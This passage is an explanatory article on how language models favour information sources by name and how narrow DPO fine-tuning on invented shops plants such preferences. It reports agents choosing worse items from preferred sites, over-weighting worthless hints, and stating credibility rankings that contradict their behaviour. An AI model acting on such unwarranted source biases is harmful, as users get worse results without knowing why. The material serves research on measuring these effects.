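# How narrow fine-tuning shifts a language model's preference for information sources, and how the shift spreads

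## What is a source preference, and what does fine-tuning change?

A source preference is a language model's tendency to choose or believe information because of where it comes from, when the competing content is equally good. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, called a "token". Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many now work as agents that search the web, read the results and give the user a hotel, a product or a citation. If two hotels meet every requirement in the request and the model keeps picking the one on Booking.com over the one on Expedia, the site has influenced the choice, and the user may never find out.

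Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Narrow fine-tuning uses a small dataset about one subject or one choice, and a few thousand examples are enough to create a source preference or reverse an existing one. It is much less clear how far such a change spreads, for example whether a model trained to favour one shop would also judge newspapers or political questions differently.

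### Preference, weighting and bias

The source of a piece of information is the outlet, site, institution or person named as its origin. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a source preference as an agent favouring items from one source over another when both satisfy the request equally well. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader idea, that a model may weigh the same information differently depending on the name attached to it. This broader idea is source weighting, or how much the named source counts relative to the content in a model's judgement. A source preference shows when the content is equally good, but weighting also matters when it isn't, because a heavily weighted source can lead a model to choose a worse item over a better one.

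A person or model that cannot check a claim has good reason to consider who made it, so preferring some sources over others is not in itself a bias. The preference is warranted when it matches how reliable each source is on the question asked, and Bayes' rule specifies how much weight to give each source.

Suppose two sources contradict each other on a yes-or-no question. The first says yes and is right 90% of the time on such questions, while the second says no and is right 60% of the time. Assume their errors are independent and that yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. If the truth is yes, the first source is right and the second wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the truth is no, the first is wrong and the second right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The odds are therefore 0.36 to 0.06 in favour of yes, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Dividing the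 first source's odds of being right (9 to 1) by the second's (1.5 to 1) gives the same odds more quickly.

On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, so researchers like to work in log-odds. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), an experiment in which a model weighs a reporter's claim about a chip drawn from an urn, shows that in general a report of reliability *q* can shift the log-odds by at most log(*q*/(1−*q*)). With natural logarithms, this limit is 2.20 for the 90% source, 0.41 for the 60% source and zero for a source that guesses by tossing a coin.

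The 86% is a degree of belief, not the rate at which the model should choose the first source's answer. A model that must give one answer does best by siding with the first source every time, and it will be right in 86% of such cases. It would be overweighting the source if it reported 99% confidence. The best answer also depends on the even prior. If earlier evidence justified odds of 9 to 1 against yes, the two reports would reduce them only to 9 to 6 against, and no would remain the better answer.

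Bias is a gap between the weight a model gives a source and the weight the source's accuracy warrants. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models hints on multiple-choice questions where guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and stated how accurate the hint's source was. For a source with accuracy *r*, the warranted shift in log-odds towards the hinted answer is log(3*r*/(1−*r*)), which is zero at 25% and negative below that. The two models tested, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved towards the hinted answer on average even when the stated accuracy was 25% or lower.

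The words "on the question asked" matter in the definition. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on health papers and 19% of the time when it was on computer vision papers. Warranted weighting would differ in the same direction, although nobody can say what the correct percentages are. How far a good record should carry over to other topics is a separate question. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), five of six models extended an informant's earned record to other natural causes but not to spiritual ones.

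No fixed ranking of sources can settle how much a model should favor one source over another. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) denies that any "perfect, context-free source hierarchy" exists. It cites a 1951 study in which Americans found an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than a newspaper, the Soviet *Pravda*. An experiment can therefore show that a source label changes a model's answer without showing that it changes the answer too much. To show that the effect is too large, an experiment needs a benchmark for reliability or a setting in which the label carries no information.

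### What a model has learned and what it reads

A language model can draw an answer from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or from its prompt, the text it is given, including any search results. Researchers call what the weights store parametric knowledge and what the prompt contains contextual knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes intra-memory conflict, when the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact, from context-memory conflict, when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. Schuster and colleagues study another kind of conflict, in which two passages in the same prompt disagree and each is attributed to a named source.

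A model's preference for a source depends on both the prompt and the model's weights. The prompt supplies the source's name, such as "Reuters" above a paragraph, and the weights determine how that name affects the model's judgment. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same prompt can produce a different judgment afterwards.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally change how much a model relies on its prompt rather than its memory. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction fine-tuning, the general training that gets a model to follow requests, at first increases reliance on the prompt, as expected, but that this reliance then falls as training continues. They saw this in several model families and traced it to properties of the training data. Fine-tuning can also give deliberate control over the choice. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and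 the Knob Behind It* (2024), fine-tuned models could follow an instruction to answer from either the prompt or prior knowledge with 85–95% accuracy. One direction in the activations of a single layer encoded the choice, and adjusting it also worked in related models that had not had this fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning can adjust a mechanism the model already has for choosing between prompt and memory, but a similar mechanism for choosing between one source and another would need separate evidence.

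A source's name can also affect how much a model learns from a text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model on statements that assigned made-up aliases to famous people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement opened with one of two random strings, which served as its source. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. In a second round, the model saw only new statements about new aliases. When it was later questioned without the statements in the prompt, its answers showed that it had learned more from those with the reliable string. The differences were small but significant. However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the statement had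 opened with a string it had never seen before than if it had opened with the reliable one. They could not explain why.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each example consists of a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, and the training adjusts the weights to make the answer more probable, token by token, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

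where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the prompt shows two search results and the example answer picks the first, the model becomes likelier to pick the first in similar circumstances. SFT includes no example of a wrong answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does include one. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer likelier relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate model to people's comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO needs only this loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

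$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected answer. In these expressions:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
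- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, with $\theta$ standing for its trainable weights.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
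- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference.

Song and colleagues set β to 0.1. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both changes are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss on one pair is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 1, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss falls to 0.554.

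The loss has fallen only modestly, but the model's behaviour has changed a great deal. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e³, about 20, so a model that began indifferent between the two now favours the chosen one about 95% of the time. Training also continues to push the answers apart. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by how wrongly the model still ranks the pair, and here that weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability, so it would also be 0.554 if the chosen answer had *lost* 1 and the rejected answer had lost 4.

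The formula has no term for the source of an answer or the reason it was chosen. Any change in the weights that separates chosen from rejected answers will lower the loss. When the chosen products match the request better and also come from a particular shop, the model can come to rely on the shop. The source is then a shortcut, a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but does not make an answer right. Song and colleagues produced preferences for invented shops in this way.

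SFT and DPO settle what the training aims at. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) settles which numbers it may change, and it works with either. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition. Where a layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix $W_0$ with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted layer computes

$$W_0 h + BAh,$$

with a scaling constant on the second term. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. For a square matrix 4,096 on a side and a rank of 16, which is what Song and colleagues chose, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, against nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. *B* starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as it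 was, and anyone who holds the adapter can subtract *BA* again and recover the original.

Even a small adapter can affect a model's answers on any topic, because the layer adds *BAh* for every input, whether the prompt concerns hotels or ethics. The effect of narrow fine-tuning stays narrow only if this extra term makes little difference on unrelated prompts, which the method does not guarantee.

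### Four distances

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on pairs of hotel listings so that it favours booking site A over booking site B. A change could then appear at four distances from the training data, so how far it seems to have spread depends on where one looks.

1. **New items from the trained source.** The model chooses between hotels it never saw in training, listed on A and B. A shift here means that it picked up on the site and did not merely memorise certain hotels.
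2. **Other sources.** The task is the same, but the sites are ones the training data never included. A fair test leaves A and B out altogether, because in a two-way choice anything that lifts A pushes down whatever stands next to it.
3. **Other tasks that involve sources.** The model decides which of two contradictory news reports to believe, or which paper to cite.
4. **Judgements that involve no source.** The model gives a view on a tax, a piece of music or a moral dilemma.

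Spread here means a change in judgements on subjects or tasks absent from the fine-tuning data, so it begins at the third distance. The distances are ordered by how much each test shares with the training. Effects need not fade steadily with distance, so a change could in principle appear at the fourth but not the third.

Studies that train source weighting stay near the start of this list. Song and colleagues tested the first distance by giving their DPO models new products under the trained labels. The second round of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, which used new statements under the trained strings, also belongs there. Schuster and colleagues tested the second distance. They trained a small model on conflicts between newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. Their aim was to stop a claim from winning merely because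 the prompt repeats it, so resistance to repetition, rather than a new source preference, carried over to the unseen sources, helped by a prompt about credibility. They say they do not know whether the effect extends to other tasks.

The other half of the evidence comes from studies that train narrow opinions or tastes and then measure unrelated judgements. These studies cover the fourth distance, but their training has nothing to do with sources. Little of the evidence in either half directly addresses the third distance. The claim that a model trained to favour a booking site will also shift its politics is an inference that combines results from two separate sets of experiments.

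## Which sources do models favour before any targeted training, and how is this measured?

Finished models already favour some sources over others, so measuring what fine-tuning changed requires measuring these preferences beforehand. Counting a model's choices is not enough, because an agent may pick one booking site more often than another for its better hotels, its position at the top of the search results, or its name, and only an effect of the name is a source preference. Researchers have separated these causes by inventing the content, by putting different labels on the same content, and by collecting enough real search results to compare options that are otherwise similar. Invented content allows the tightest control, while real search results are closer to what users get.

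### Invented facts under invented names

Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources, so no model can have learned the answers in training. They began with 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, each with a table of attributes, and made conflicting versions of each table by changing a single value. In one pair, the tables differ only in the date of birth of a woman named Sarah Kim, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The altered values were about as plausible as the originals, since the 13 models chose them between 49% and 54% of the time when the sources were not labelled.

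The sources were government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. An invented newspaper has no political leaning or track record, so the test measures how a model treats newspapers in general rather than what it has learned about a particular one.

The measurement has four steps.

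1. The model sees both tables without sources and must answer a question about the disputed value with A or B. The researchers read off the probabilities of the two letters and rescale them to add up to one.
2. The model sees the same tables again, now with a source named above each.
3. The researchers subtract the first probability of A from the second.
4. They repeat this with the tables in the opposite order and average over all 7,440 conflicts.

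If *C* is the prompt without sources and *C′* the prompt with them, the score for one conflict is

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

A model that gives A a probability of 55% without labels and 70% with them has a score of 0.15, or 15 percentage points, in favour of A's source. Because the score is based on probabilities rather than written answers, it captures shifts too small to change the answer. Many of the models also favour whichever table is in a particular position, and reversing the order prevents this position bias from being mistaken for a source preference.

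All 13 models gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Among the named sources, governments ranked highest, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The ranking varied less than the size of the effect. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, a government source gained 29.6 points against a table with no source but only 3.4 against a social media user.

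Every model also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the same circulation figures as article numbers, so it was not simply a preference for larger numbers. Age, gender and academic titles had weak effects.

A civil registry is probably more reliable about birth dates than a social media user, so the models' ranking is not by itself evidence of bias. Their response to repetition is harder to justify. Schuster and colleagues showed the government's table once and the social media user's table twice, under the same username both times. The second copy added no evidence, yet all the models now sided with the social media user, and the repetition moved their answers by 30 points on average. Two different users with a table each had a similar effect, 34 points. Naming both users above a single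 table moved the answers by only 6 points, which suggests that the models responded mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of users.

The source a model says it finds more credible is often not a good guide to how it behaves. Schuster and colleagues also asked models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. The stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger in 139 combinations, and had the opposite direction in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B sided with young informants over old ones when the two disagreed about a fact, but named the old ones as more credible when asked.

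The models in these tests had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. When they were allowed to reply "Can't be answered", most models rarely did so, even though nothing in the prompt could settle the dispute. With this option, 11 of the 13 models kept the same ranking of sources.

### The same content under real names

Khan and colleagues measured how real sources, with their existing reputations, influence 12 models from six providers. They too compared direct questions about sources with indirect tests, in which the model chooses between two items that have the same content but different source names. For news, they had a language model write two reports of the same event. For research papers, they had ChatGPT paraphrase each title and abstract twice, so that a model couldn't favour one version because only one was machine-written. For products, they used the same description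 for every shop.

Every source met every other source equally often, so the score could be simple:

$$P(s) = \frac{\text{comparisons that source } s \text{ won}}{\text{comparisons that included } s}.$$

A source that makes no difference scores 50%. Scores from larger models such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4 were furthest from 50%, while those from the smallest Llama and Qwen models stayed close to it. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the sources alike, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the web text their training data share. But two models built on Llama-3.1-8B had markedly different preferences after different later training, so a finished model's preferences do not come from its pretraining text alone.

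The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time when its name was on electronics and 51% of the time when it was on groceries, which looks sensible. Other results looked less sensible, and some count as errors even without a benchmark for reliability, because the prompts gave the same information in different words. Models treated an outlet that was "K years old" differently from one "established in year Y". GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, 53% under its handle on X and 51% under the address of its X page. Some models favoured outlets with more followers and others favoured those with fewer. The only credential that all the models treated consistently was the h5-index, a citation count for journals and conferences, and they always preferred a higher one.

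In the indirect news test, Khan and colleagues asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. This wording is one weakness of the test, because when two reports say the same thing, the outlet's reputation is about the only evidence for judging their standards. A model that uses the outlet's name may just be answering the question as asked.

Khan and colleagues' study of real news is closer to ordinary use. For each of 3,855 events, the model had to pick one of three articles from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with the names swapped between articles, a source swap test that changes the label but not the content. Showing the names changed the selection substantially. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist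 outlets more often, and right-leaning articles were often chosen when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Part of the apparent political slant in such selections is therefore a response to the outlet's name. Instructing the models not to favour any outlet had little effect.

The origin of these preferences is still unclear. Khan and colleagues checked one simple explanation, that models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. In ten large text collections, Fox News appeared near the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC did, but it ranked low and they ranked high.

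### Live search

On the open web, an agent chooses among results that differ in content and list position as well as source, rather than between matched pairs. One site's hotel may have a pool, for example, while another's has parking. Song and colleagues measured source preferences under these conditions, with 12 agent models and 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. The agent wrote its own query, received up to ten results with a title, an excerpt and a web address, and selected any number of them to show the user.

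To find comparable results, the researchers broke each request into requirements, such as a price limit or a sea view, and had another language model judge which requirements each result met. They hid the site names from this model, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Two results from different sites form a matched pair if they meet exactly the same requirements, not just the same number of them.

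The researchers controlled for position separately by showing each list in every rotation, so a list of nine results took nine runs and each item appeared once in each position. They then compared the two items in a pair at each position. If the agent selected the Walmart item when it was third but not the Amazon item when that was third, the comparison counted as a win for Walmart. If it selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

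A plain average of wins and losses would mislead, because a site that mostly meets weak rivals would look strong. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that works out ratings for all competitors at once and so allows for the opposition each of them faced. In the version with ties, a source with rating $\beta_s$ that meets the average source, whose rating is zero, wins, loses and ties with probabilities proportional to

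$$e^{\beta_s}, \qquad 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nu e^{\beta_s/2},$$

where the tie parameter $\nu$ is larger when ties are more common. The preference score is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss:

$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta_s/2}}.$$

If a source has a rating of 0.5 and the tie parameter is 1, the three quantities are 1.649, 1 and 1.284, which add up to 3.933. The source wins 41.9% of comparisons, loses 25.4% and ties the rest. Its score is therefore 16.5 percentage points, which means the model predicts that the agent will select its items that much more often than matching items from an average source. With a tie parameter of 4, the same rating would give only 8.3 points, because the agent would treat the two items alike in most comparisons.

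A single rating per source is a simplification. Across pairs of sources, the scores implied by the fitted model correlated with the observed scores at 0.54 to 0.76, so some sites do better or worse against certain others than their ratings suggest.

All 12 agents preferred some sources and avoided others in each of the three domains. Of the 144 scores for the four most frequent sources in each domain (12 agents × 3 domains × 4 sources), 110 differed significantly from zero. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. The agents largely agreed, as the range of scores for some familiar sites shows.

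| Source | Type of request | Lowest score among the 12 agents | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Target | Products | 0 | +12 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology | Papers | +16 | +47 |
| Medium | Papers | −26 | −5 |

Walmart and Target are both general retailers, yet all 12 agents significantly preferred Walmart and only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The agents openly disagreed in only a few cases, such as Amazon, which GPT-5.4-nano avoided and the other 11 preferred.

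Song and colleagues next asked whether such preferences are strong enough to cost the user something. They took pairs in which one item met all the requirements that the other met and one more besides, and kept the comparisons in which the agent selected only one of the two. They call it an inversion when the agent selected the worse item. The median inversion rates were:

- 68% when the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source.
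- 19% when both came from neutral sources.
- 2% when the worse item came from an avoided source and the better one from a preferred source.

These numbers do not isolate the effect of a source's name. In shopping, the frequent sources that most agents avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram. A video about a rug can meet every listed requirement without giving the user anything to buy, so an agent that chooses a shop's slightly worse rug instead may be serving the user well. Avoidance also had a larger effect than attraction. In every domain, most agents made more inversions when comparing a neutral source with an avoided one than when comparing a preferred source with a neutral one.

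### Hiding and swapping the source

To find out how much a source's name contributes, Song and colleagues replayed the saved searches of 11 of the agents with the web addresses removed and every mention of a site replaced by "the website". Restoring this information raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 agents, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the resulting increase in the gap between the two groups.

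Hiding the source names weakened the models' preferences but did not eliminate them. Items that meet the same listed requirements can still differ in ways that matter, and a page may reveal its source without naming it. For example, one eBay listing states the condition, quantity available and item number in a style that regular users of the site would recognise.

The source swap test avoids this problem by keeping the text fixed and changing only the source label. Song and colleagues took matched pairs of items, one from a source the agent preferred and one from a source it avoided. They removed all mentions of the sites from the text and displayed an address under each item. The agent had to choose one item from each pair four times, once for each combination of item order and true or swapped addresses.

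An agent that always picks the rug with the clearer description chooses each address half the time, because that rug has the preferred address in two of the four presentations and the avoided address in the other two. An agent that always picks the top result also chooses each address half the time. If an agent chooses the preferred address more often than that, the address must therefore be the reason.

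In every domain, every agent chose the item with the preferred address more often than the item with the avoided one. In shopping, the gap ranged from 19.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 64.7 for Llama-4-Maverick, which chose the item with the preferred address 82% of the time and the item with the avoided one 18% of the time. The gaps were smaller for scholarly papers (8.8 to 21.4 points) and for accommodation (2.5 to 24.1 points), and three of the 12 accommodation gaps were not statistically significant. Each pair set one of the agent's favourite sources against one it tended to avoid, so the gap between two neutral shops would presumably be much smaller.

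The label may still have carried useful information. Agents saw only a short excerpt of each page, which often left out something the user had asked about, and they sometimes used the source to fill the gap. For a request with a $50 limit, one agent picked a Walmart shirt over an eBay shirt although neither excerpt gave a price, reasoning, as a human shopper might, that Walmart's prices are typically low.

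Such reasoning has some basis. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each agent, those whose items met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 in accommodation and 0.68 for papers. This fits the idea that agents learned which sites tend to have good items and kept using that knowledge when the items they were comparing were equally good. Song and colleagues could not inspect the agents' training data, so they tested the idea by training smaller models on invented shops.

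### Advice of stated accuracy

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* tested two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, on four-option questions with hints that included the source's accuracy. Each hint gave an independent predictor's answer, such as D, and the probability that the predictor was correct. When it was wrong, the predictor chose at random among the three wrong options, and the hint included this too. The models reasoned before answering. The researchers sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint, measured how much the log-odds of the hinted option changed, and compared this with the change warranted by Bayes' rule.

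| Stated accuracy | Warranted shift | Gemma's shift | Qwen's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

In the top row, the predictor has a stated accuracy of 0%, which means it is always wrong, so the model should never choose the option it names. Without a hint, both models chose that option about 49% of the time. With the hint, Gemma chose it 73% of the time and Qwen 79%.

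The stated accuracy had little effect on the models' shifts, as the rest of the table shows. Between 5% and 95% accuracy, the warranted shift grows by 5.89, while Qwen's grew by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Gemma gave unreliable advice too much weight and highly reliable advice too little. Qwen's shift was almost exactly right at 95%, but probably by accident, since it reacted nearly as strongly to a source no better than chance.

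The shifts measure how often the models chose an answer, which may not match how strongly they believed it. This makes the lower rows of the table harder to interpret, but not the upper ones, where the advice is right no more often than chance and so gives no reason to choose the hinted option more often.

The models generally shifted towards whichever answer a hint suggested, but the size of the shift depended on the source. A dog's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option by at least 2, nearly the same as a friend's, and a professor's hint raised them somewhat more. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds rose by only about 0.44 in both Qwen and Gemma. The wording also mattered. When the hint said a professor thought the answer was *not* a given option, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

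Training that rewards agreement could produce such a pull. The researchers taught a very small network to answer questions with hints from an informative source and a worthless one, then rewarded it equally for following either. It began to follow the worthless source too, though it still responded more to the informative one. It is unknown whether the same thing happened to Qwen and Gemma. Sampling so many answers from much larger models was too expensive, so it is also unknown whether they would react to the hints in this way.

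The other designs have no warranted shift to compare their results with. Calculating one for Booking.com and Expedia would require knowing how often each site's listings are accurate. The designs also use different units. Schuster and colleagues measure shifts in percentage points of probability, and the size of the shift from the same evidence depends on the model's starting probability. A log-odds shift of 1 raises an answer's probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. A small shift in percentage points may therefore mean that the label had little influence or that the model was already nearly certain.

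### What deployed assistants cite

Outside the laboratory, the sources an assistant cites are the easiest thing to observe. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models about each of the 35 US Senate races on each of the 18 days before the November 2026 election and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites. Claude hardly ever cited either and relied on news, Wikipedia and polls. The most-used news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok.

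A citation depends on the query the model writes, the pages the search engine returns and the model's choice among them, so Grok's citations of the *New York Times* are not enough to show that it prefers the newspaper. The models also searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini barely searched for polls. A model that searches for polls will find sites that report them, regardless of which source names it favours. This may also explain why the assistants' citations overlapped so little, even though the agents that Song and colleagues studied largely agreed about which sources to favour.

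Citation counts can even rank outlets in the opposite order from citation rates. Suppose one outlet appears in 100 search results and a model cites it 20 times, while another appears in 10 and the model cites it 5 times. The first has four times as many citations, but the model cited the second at two and a half times the rate (50% against 20%). That higher rate might only mean that the second outlet's articles answered the question better. To show a preference, an audit would need a record of the pages each model retrieved but did not cite, and some way to compare pages of equal quality or to show the model the same page under another outlet's name.

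## How does fine-tuning create a preference for a source?

Fine-tuning can create a source preference even if no training example mentions trust or reliability, as long as a source, or some trace of it in the text, tends to appear with the examples that the training rewards. Researchers have shown this in models that choose between products and in the search systems that decide which texts a language model reads. A related effect changes how much a model learns from a document in later training.

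### Choosing between products

Song and colleagues invented three pairs of shops so that no model could favour one beforehand: Kelto and Varnis, Temnuki and Dalnuki, and Roveki and Tavumi. The first shop in each pair was the target. The products were real and came from saved web searches. The researchers removed the original shop from each listing and added one of the invented names on a separate line.

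Every training example showed a shopping request and two products, one of which met exactly one more requirement than the other. The chosen answer selected the better product, the rejected answer selected the worse one, and neither gave a reason. Which product was better never depended on the shop. The three versions of the training data had the same requests, product texts and correct answers. They differed only in how often the target's name appeared on the better product, which was in 50% of the pairs ("balanced"), 80% ("aligned") or 20% ("reversed").

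The training set had 5,000 pairs, drawn from 835 requests. Each pair appeared in both orders so that neither shop could benefit from its position, and the models trained on the full set four times. The three models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B, are small by current standards.

The test used requests that had not appeared in training, and this time both products met the same requirements. Each pair appeared four times, once for each combination of product order and shop names. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible selections and counted the likelier one, without asking the model to write an answer.

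| Training | Target's name on the better product | Target chosen when products were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | about 50% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| Aligned | 80% | 70.1–75.1% |
| Reversed | 20% | 24.5–28.5% |

The ranges cover the three models, with each model's result averaged over the three pairs of shops. Balanced training used just as many examples and left the models indifferent, so the preference comes from the association between the shop and the better product, not from DPO alone. Song and colleagues found similar swings with Amazon, a shop the models already knew and favoured.

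The aligned and reversed results are almost symmetrical. Every example offered a choice between the same two shops, so choosing Kelto always meant avoiding Varnis, and the experiment cannot show whether a model learned to choose Kelto or to avoid Varnis.

### The shop as a shortcut

A model that understood every request and description perfectly would have got every training example right without the shop's name, because the better product always met one more requirement. But small models make mistakes and short product descriptions can be ambiguous, and in those cases the name helped.

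Bayes' rule determines how much the names should count. In the aligned data, the target's product was the better one four times out of five, so the names alone give odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, or log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39. Suppose the descriptions, as far as the model can judge them, favour the other product by 2 to 1. The researchers assigned the names without regard to the descriptions, so the two pieces of evidence are independent and the combined odds are 4 to 2, or 2 to 1 for the target. A model that chooses the target's product in this case will be right two times out of three. If the descriptions favoured the other product by 10 to 1, the combined odds would be 10 to 4 against the target, and the model should choose the other product.

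Giving the shop some weight was therefore warranted in the training data, but not in the test, where both products met the same requirements. Since neither product was better, the log-odds that the shop's name provided about quality fell from 1.39 to zero. The model was still asked which result better satisfied the request, with no indication that the two were equal, and it kept using a clue that had worked in training.

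The 70–75% is the share of choices in which the target shop was the model's likelier selection, so it need not match the 80% association in the training data. A model that had only the shop's name to go on would have picked the target every time, even if the association had been 60%. The rate stayed below 100% because the products' wording and order also influenced the choice. Each name appears equally often on each product, so when wording or order determines the choice, each shop is chosen half the time. The name must therefore have determined at least 40% to 50% of the choices, which is twice the excess over 50%.

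If models use a source to fill gaps in a product description, supplying the missing information should weaken their preference for that source. Song and colleagues tested this with five finished models and real shops by adding the same acceptable price to both products. All five then chose the preferred shop less often. The rate fell by 28.3 percentage points in Tulu-3-8B, from 87.6%, and by 17.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B. It fell by only 2.8 to 7.1 points in the other three, and two of those, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-4-Maverick, still chose the preferred shop about nine times out of ten. For these models, the missing price explains only a small part of the preference.

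The experiment with invented shops shows that an association between source and quality is enough to create a preference, but not that models came to favour Walmart this way. The correlation between the quality of a site's items and the agents' preference for it was positive for every model in every domain, as the shortcut account would predict, but unstable. In shopping, it fell from 0.82 among the ten most frequent sites to 0.58 among the thirty most frequent. Real training data also contain thousands of sites, and few would be linked to quality as neatly as Kelto was.

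The experiment covers only the first of the four distances, and it kept the task and the wording of the prompt the same. Song and colleagues report no test of whether a model trained on Kelto and Varnis treats other shops differently, believes different news reports or changes its views on anything else. The products in each test pair were equally good, so the results don't show how often the new preference would outweigh a difference in quality, although the 2-to-1 example suggests that it sometimes would.

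### Retrieving text

Before a language model can compare sources, a search system has to find them. Many systems use a dense retriever, built on an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers. The system encodes all its passages in advance and the user's query when it arrives. It then scores each passage *d* against the query *q* with a dot product,

$$s(q,d) = h_q(q)\cdot h_d(d),$$

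where $h_q(q)$ and $h_d(d)$ are the two vectors. The dot product multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The passages with the highest scores go into the language model's prompt, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation.

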